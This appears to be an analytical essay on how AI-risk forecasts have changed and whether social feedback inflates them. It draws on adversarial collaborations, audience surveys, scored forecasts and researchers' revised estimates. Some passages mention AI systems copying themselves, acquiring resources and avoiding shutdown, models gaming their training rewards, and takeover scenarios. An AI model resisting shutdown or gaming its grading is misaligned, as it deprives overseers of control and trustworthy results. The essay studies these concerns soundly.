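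The superforecaster Peter McCluskey had read so much LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed. Critics of the AI safety community would expect this of someone who spends a lot of time among like-minded people, but it also means the sceptics may not have heard the best case for concern.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

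The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, the adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. In this format, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues described the results in a 2024 report, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025.

The Institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the EA community recommended this second group.

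Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts, including some from DeepMind, and read material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended.

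The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, but the concerned group's median was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics'.

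Little of this movement came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, one now thought a takeover more likely relative to an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth increase only corrected a typing error.)

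Both groups could explain the other side's case. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each position, and opponents' lists closely matched supporters' lists. Most participants in each group were satisfied with the other group, so open hostility doesn't explain the result. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Ezra Karger said he didn't think there was any evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

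This is good evidence that sceptics don't give low estimates just because nobody has explained the danger to them. It is weaker evidence about the concerned group, who had no comparable reading list. If few people have developed the sceptical case in depth, the concerned participants mostly heard what 11 sceptics could put together in two months.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

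Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for more careful ones, nearly all about events by the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk by 2100 if the event happened.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%.

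The gap between Blake and Yael would therefore grow to about 30 points or shrink to about 19. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the study combined into 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is about one point smaller than the original 22.7 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

The participants were less stubborn than the 5% figure suggests. Yael's possible rise and fall must average out to zero under Yael's own probabilities, as for any consistent forecaster, so Yael expects no convergence. The small reduction appears only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does. Similarly, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%. But the median sceptic would rise tenfold, to 1%, if testers did find these abilities.

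People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but some lowered them during the project because policymakers had started to take notice.

### Whose change of mind counts

The table shows how four possible events by 2030 would affect each group's median estimate of the risk by 2100. (Each figure is a separate median, so the two figures in a cell needn't balance around the group's starting point.)

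| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Sceptics: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Testers find the abilities described above | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |

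Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who all work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about these researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all, and one explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

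This could be deference, which would support the feedback charge. If members of a community wait for one another to move, their forecasts will respond slowly to outside evidence. But Rosenberg and colleagues think it is more likely that if people whose reasoning someone trusts have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising that would convince that person too.

A follow-up question could help distinguish participants who use their peers as a source of information from those who defer to them. Participants could say how much they would change their estimate if their peers changed their minds, and then how much they would change it if they had already read their peers' reasons. Those who would still move further because of who held the opinion, after taking the reasons into account, would be deferring.

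Both explanations apply to the sceptics as well. The concerned group would learn more if superforecasters changed their minds than the sceptics would if alignment researchers did. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that only the worried community ignores outsiders. But two groups that trust different people can continue to disagree even if everyone is honest. By the study's calculation, learning whether the alignment researchers had changed their minds would increase disagreement by about 10% in expectation, because only the concerned group would respond.

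### Trust in theoretical arguments

The groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Both groups saw a 5% chance of a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, but only the concerned group would find one reassuring.

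A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of steps that would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires four failures, each with a 30% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8%. If survival requires four successes, each with a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of extinction is 34%. Neither set of assumptions looks unreasonable, but the choice between them largely determines the estimate.

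The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly beside something more intelligent. More facts about current AI systems wouldn't settle which comparison to use.

Differences in how much people trust theory could explain much of the link between longtermism and high AI risk estimates, without any feedback between them. Someone comfortable with long abstract arguments may be more easily persuaded both that the far future should dominate present decisions and that AI is likely to destroy it. But a community that admires such arguments may also teach its members to trust them. The project couldn't separate these possibilities because it didn't follow people from before they joined the community.

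### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI over a longer period: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
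| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought people would still be needed for some important tasks, robots would take longer to develop, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

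The sceptics therefore took the risk seriously, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk". The two groups' agreement on forecasts for the year 3023 suggests that group loyalty did not make people resist everything the other side believed. But neither group had built a reputation on those forecasts, so members could agree about them without harming their standing.

The ratio between the groups' estimates is so much smaller mainly because of the wider set of harms, not the longer period. Counting those harms reduces the ratio from about 170 to less than five even by 2100. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the focus on extinction potentially misleading for this reason. They otherwise agreed with the concerned group, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

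The timing of the harm still affects priorities. If severe harm is most likely after 2200, later generations will have time to prevent it and will know far more about the technology. The sceptics' 30% and the concerned group's 40% therefore have different implications for what to fund now.

### Motivated reasoning and the study's limits

Rosenberg and colleagues were struck that thoughtful people had debated for so long and "converged very little". They asked how much such beliefs depend on explicit arguments, on worldviews that are hard to put into words, or on "potentially non-epistemic factors", and cited Kunda's review of motivated reasoning. They raised that last possibility for both groups but didn't claim to have found it in either. The project didn't vary participants' jobs or friends, so it couldn't show whether these influenced anyone's estimate.

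Stubborn disagreement also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed scholars said they had updated their beliefs to some extent after an adversarial collaboration, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The sample was also small, and the Institute chose participants partly because they disagreed so strongly. Their failure to agree is weak evidence about people with estimates of 2% or 5%, who may be easier to persuade. The study had no comparison group that followed the news about GPT-4 without joining the discussions, so it's hard to tell how much the discussions affected estimates.

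Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on AI safety, so it had a stake in the result. Its staff helped choose the concerned participants and the sceptics' reading, and a panel of its researchers would have judged whether AI had caused a catastrophe. If it wanted support for its priorities, it would presumably have liked the sceptics to become worried, but they didn't. Its influence could still have affected which arguments they heard.

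A third group with no commitment on AI would have helped more than extra hours of debate. If people new to the subject heard both sides and ended up near 20%, it would be harder to attribute the concerned group's estimates to loyalty. Estimates near 0.1% would support the sceptics, though newcomers could still be misled if one side had better advocates.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studies a less experienced group, the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and the paper compares the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and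 after the event.

The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was only one step on a seven-step scale. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
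|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' fall comes from only two people, but the general pattern is clear. People who already knew the arguments moved less, as they should if the talk told them little that was new. This also helps explain why weeks of debate barely affected the adversarial collaboration. (The Harvard scale would have missed the sceptics' change anyway, because its lowest answer was "under 5%".)

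Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive talk can make people more confident whether or not its claims are true. Attendees chose to come to an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

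Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who knew little. Afterwards, those with less prior knowledge tended to give higher risk estimates. If hearing the case for danger had a large and lasting effect, the more knowledgeable attendees should have arrived more worried. Perhaps the effect fades as people encounter objections, or perhaps the newcomers and experts who chose to attend differed in other ways. Asking the same people again a few months later would show whether the effect lasts.

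The result makes one part of the feedback charge more plausible, because if a single evening can raise newcomers' estimates by 12 points, a community that mostly introduces people to AI through arguments for danger could raise them too. Whether this is a bias depends on why the newcomers changed their estimates. Repeating the event with an equally capable sceptic as the speaker would help answer that. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by a similar amount, they would probably be following the speaker, whichever side the speaker took.

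## How forecasts have fared and how views have moved

If commitment to a cause raises people's risk estimates, those estimates should rise gradually year after year, whatever the news. Evidence can raise them too, so telling the two causes apart requires some idea of how a reasonable person's estimate should change over time.

### What a consistent forecaster can expect

A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and sees a one-in-four chance that alarming news next year will raise their estimate to 25%. Without that news, their estimate must fall to 5%, because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. If they expected to stay at 10% without the news, their average future estimate would be 13.75%, so that should be their estimate now.

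Carlsmith, whose report for Open Philanthropy broke the case for AI risk into steps, worked out in a 2023 essay that the chance of an estimate later growing by a factor of *x* can never exceed 1/*x*. He applied this to David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later thought even that was too high. Anyone who holds that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever raising it above 0.2%. A similar limit applies to estimates near 100%. Someone at 99.99%, the figure that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, must see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

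The rule limits the average change in a forecast, but the likely direction of change can still be predictable. Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested an example to Carlsmith. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They should expect to pass that point without seeing a sign, which would raise their risk estimate to 10%. People who think advanced AI is likely, probably harmless and hard to assess before it arrives are in a similar position. They can expect their worry to grow a little as AI improves, but a jump to 50% would mean that something had surprised them or that their first estimate was wrong.

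A fixed end date gives forecasters a reason to lower their risk estimates as time passes. If someone spreads a 10% risk of catastrophe evenly over the years to 2100, they should lower their estimate slightly after each year without one. A rising estimate therefore needs more explanation if it has a fixed end date than if it doesn't.

The rule also assumes that people trust their future judgement. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying who knows they will overestimate the risk of a crash once on the plane, and so shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Researchers who expect to become more worried only because their new colleagues are worried have the same reason not to raise their estimates now.

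### When many people move the same way

Suppose 100 forecasters all start with a forecast of 10%, and each has a one-in-four chance of raising it to 25%. If each learns something different, about 25 will raise their forecasts, and the chance that 50 or more will is less than one in a million. An observer who saw 60 do so should suspect that something besides evidence had pushed their forecasts up.

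If all 100 people learn from the same event, such as the release of a surprisingly capable model, their forecasts will rise or fall together. The chance that all of them rise is then one in four. A single surprise can therefore make unbiased people appear to be following one another.

This excuse becomes weaker over a long period, because the 1/*x* limit applies to the total change, however many steps it takes. A community whose estimate rises from 1% to 20% over ten years should have started out thinking that such a rise had at most a 5% chance of happening. It can still happen, but the community's members should be able to say what surprised them.

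Even an unexplained upward drift doesn't show that the latest estimates are too high. Estimates can also drift upward because people take years to absorb evidence, in which case the early estimates were too low. Carlsmith suspects that this happened to him. He had expected language models to improve fast, yet when he tried the new ones in 2023, part of him was still surprised. The feedback charge is right only if the early estimates were about right and the later ones are inflated, which would produce the same upward drift.

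### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

Outcomes provide a more direct test. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

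| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

AI progressed faster than the experts expected, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. If commitment to AI work had inflated the experts' expectations, progress should have fallen short of them. This is good evidence against the version of the charge in which worried people exaggerate how fast AI is improving.

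The four results are only weak evidence that the experts are better guides to AI progress than the superforecasters. The rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four, and if they count as one result, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 600,000 tonnes and superforecasters 320,000. Specialists may simply expect their own field to move quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on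 AI and less accurate on climate.

The experts had no such edge across all 38 questions, where the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

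The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Sceptics therefore can't claim that the best forecasters dismiss the danger, nor can worried experts claim that their more accurate forecasts on AI tests reflect a better record overall.

Skill at forecasting AI in particular could still be linked to worry about AI, but four overlapping questions about AI, mixed in with others about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, are too few to detect a link.

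### Being right about progress and being right about catastrophe

People who warned about AI early deserve some of the credit they often get for foreseeing its progress, but predicting fast progress is separate from predicting catastrophe.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to slow progress, 40% to fast progress that turns out harmless, and 10% to fast progress that ends in catastrophe. They then see results that are three times as likely if progress is fast. The three chances become 25%, 60% and 15%. Even if they became certain that progress was fast, the chance of catastrophe would only reach 20%, because the results would not favour the catastrophic version over the harmless one.

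The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress justifies only a modest correction to their risk estimate. If their 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 assumed a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would exist by then, treating such AI as certain would double the estimate to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Faster progress could also make AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Adjusting for this would close more of the gap, but the scored questions didn't test judgements about how dangerous AI would be.

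Being ahead of the consensus can also make a forecaster look better than they are. Suppose twenty events each have an 80% chance of happening, and most people say 80% while one bold forecaster says 98%. As sixteen of the events approach, everyone else's estimates rise toward 98%, so the bold forecaster seems to have been right early. But the other four events don't happen, and the bold forecaster's average squared error over all twenty is 0.19, worse than the crowd's 0.16. Someone who remembers only the sixteen successes will wrongly think the bold forecaster is more accurate.

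Humanity's survival so far is little evidence for the sceptics' view. In 2022 both the sceptics and the experts were almost sure that AI wouldn't cause extinction by 2030, so surviving until then won't favour one group's forecasts over the other's.

Earlier signs of trouble would be more informative, for example whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. But if finding such signs raises concern, failing to find them should lower it. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried researcher who would accept experiments as reasons to worry more, but only theoretical arguments as reasons to worry less. Anyone who follows this rule will grow more worried over the years whatever the experiments find. That would produce the drift that critics suspect, even if money and status had no influence.

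### One panel, nine months apart

Surveying the same people again prevents changes in a group's membership from shifting its average. In spring 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated a question from its first survey, in summer 2025, about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and covers people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

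| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of the 264 people stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. That is roughly 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time. If the community were under steady pressure to raise its estimates, they should have risen more uniformly.

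The superforecasters also moved more than the experts, halving the gap between them. In the first survey, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, but by the second they most often chose "technology of the century". On some questions they now expected faster progress than the experts did. For example, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Superforecasters have few ties to effective altruism, so shared evidence explains this shift better than loyalty to the cause does.

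They may still be moving too slowly. When the survey opened in April, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate, and both groups expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. In early May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These forecasts concern how much AI will change the world, not how dangerous it will be. Superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact the most, and in the same survey 70% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

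### What individuals changed, and why

When people publish dated estimates, readers can see what changed their minds. These people are not a representative sample, because someone who stops worrying about AI may also stop writing about it. Their reasons are still more informative than the direction their estimates moved.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, raising his risk estimate from about 5% to above 10%. He explained a year later that he had noticed a conflict in his original numbers. He had thought it only 65% likely that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070, so an overall risk of 5% implied that he would put the danger at about 8% once he was face to face with such systems, but he expected to be far more frightened than that.

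No experiment prompted this reasoning, so a critic could call it giving in to imagined fear. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but trusts his future self, who will have seen much more. That extra evidence is a good reason to anticipate what he will learn but a weaker reason to anticipate what he will feel, especially for someone employed by the main funder of AI safety work.

When Carlsmith left that job in late 2025, he gave a "double-digit" probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He had spent much of the year writing up the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and the work had made him more pessimistic. He moved to Anthropic, where he thought most staff were less worried than he was. He acknowledged that his colleagues, his salary and any shares he held could distort his views, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could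 leave. If his estimate falls there, observers will face the Bay Area puzzle in reverse, unsure whether he learned something reassuring from the inside or absorbed the company's outlook.

Toby Ord's estimate has been steadier. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said that none of the figures in his book, including the 10% for AI, had moved far and that the changes in AI had "no clear direction" for the overall risk. He said language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, so the takeover scenario in his book applied to them less directly. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously, but some of the world's largest companies were now racing one another.

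In the same talk, Ord lowered his view of the risk from climate change and raised his view of the risk from nuclear war, so committed longtermists do sometimes revise downward. He did not change his figure for AI, although ChatGPT made the subject fashionable in those years. But he usually rounds his figures to the nearest factor of ten, so even a doubling might not show.

Ord also distinguished two reasons for lowering a risk estimate. Climate risk fell partly because countries had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because researchers had ruled out some of the most extreme responses to carbon dioxide. Only the second reason means that the earlier estimate was too high. The concerned forecasters who lowered their AI estimates in 2023 because policymakers had started to pay attention had the first kind of reason, so their revisions don't imply that they had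 exaggerated the risk before.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. He doubted that AI improving itself would set off an intelligence explosion, but he couldn't rule out AI this powerful within nine months and remained very worried about that possibility.

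Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, publicly revise their forecast dates every few months. After they released a new forecasting model, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they objected to substantial errors in this and similar coverage.

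Three months after releasing their model, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought forward their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Their reasons included a measurement that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would need to handle reliably before it could replace programmers, from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. They also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automation even sooner, while noting that many others disagreed. An outsider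 can check the measurement, but the other two reasons leave more room for mood and deference.

Opinion in the field about AI timelines can shift quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work before they were useful. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Yet an index that combines about forty tests had been climbing at a roughly constant rate since September 2024, which suggests that people were overreacting to whatever they had tried last. They did so in both directions, which doesn't fit a community that can only become more alarmed.

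Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate was around 50% in the early 2010s, by Ben Garfinkel's account, and had risen to near-certainty by 2022. This is consistent with the updating rule, since someone at 50% can expect about an even chance of ending up close to 100%. It is harder to say which evidence justified the rise. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* describes an increasingly common view among people who discuss AI risk online, that AI has developed more smoothly than Yudkowsky's models predicted and that language models behave differently from the systems he had in mind.

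Ord made a similar point in 2024. Yudkowsky had expected AI to quickly surpass the range of human ability because nothing is special about that range. Language models learn from human writing, which pulls them quickly up to the human level, and Ord thought they might then level off. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, so in mathematics at least, AI was going beyond what people had already written down. If Yudkowsky's critics are right that AI has developed more smoothly than he expected, he should have lowered his estimate of the risk somewhat, unless the danger never depended on sudden progress.

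### Warnings in late 2026

Paul Christiano's change of mind stands out among those of 2026. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group named him as one of the five alignment researchers whose views would influence them most. He had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Forbes Australia, he told a Toronto audience in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

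A warning from someone who had been relatively hopeful is more informative than one from someone who was always sure of disaster and would have given it anyway. Christiano also gave a specific mechanism for his worry, which is that training rewards models for high scores and they are learning to game the grading. Still, he has spent his career in this field, and he issued the September warning while announcing that he was joining an OpenAI safety team to reduce the risk. He also gave no percentage, so nobody can say how far his view moved.

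According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who are guessing tend to pick round numbers like 10%, and Hinton has also said that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess, according to Axios.

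There is more agreement about the present. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. METR considered the company's evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

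METR's verdict is evidence against the idea that everyone who studies these dangers for a living finds them wherever they look. It also reconciles Hubinger's two judgements, since the risk can be low now and high over ten years if models are safe mainly because they are weak.

The updating rule applies here as well. Someone who accepts METR's explanation and expects much more capable models within a few years should include in today's estimate both the likely loss of the main source of reassurance and the chance that better safeguards will replace it. If they wait for each new model before becoming more worried, their estimate will rise step by step, and to outsiders it will look like the drift that critics blame on the community.
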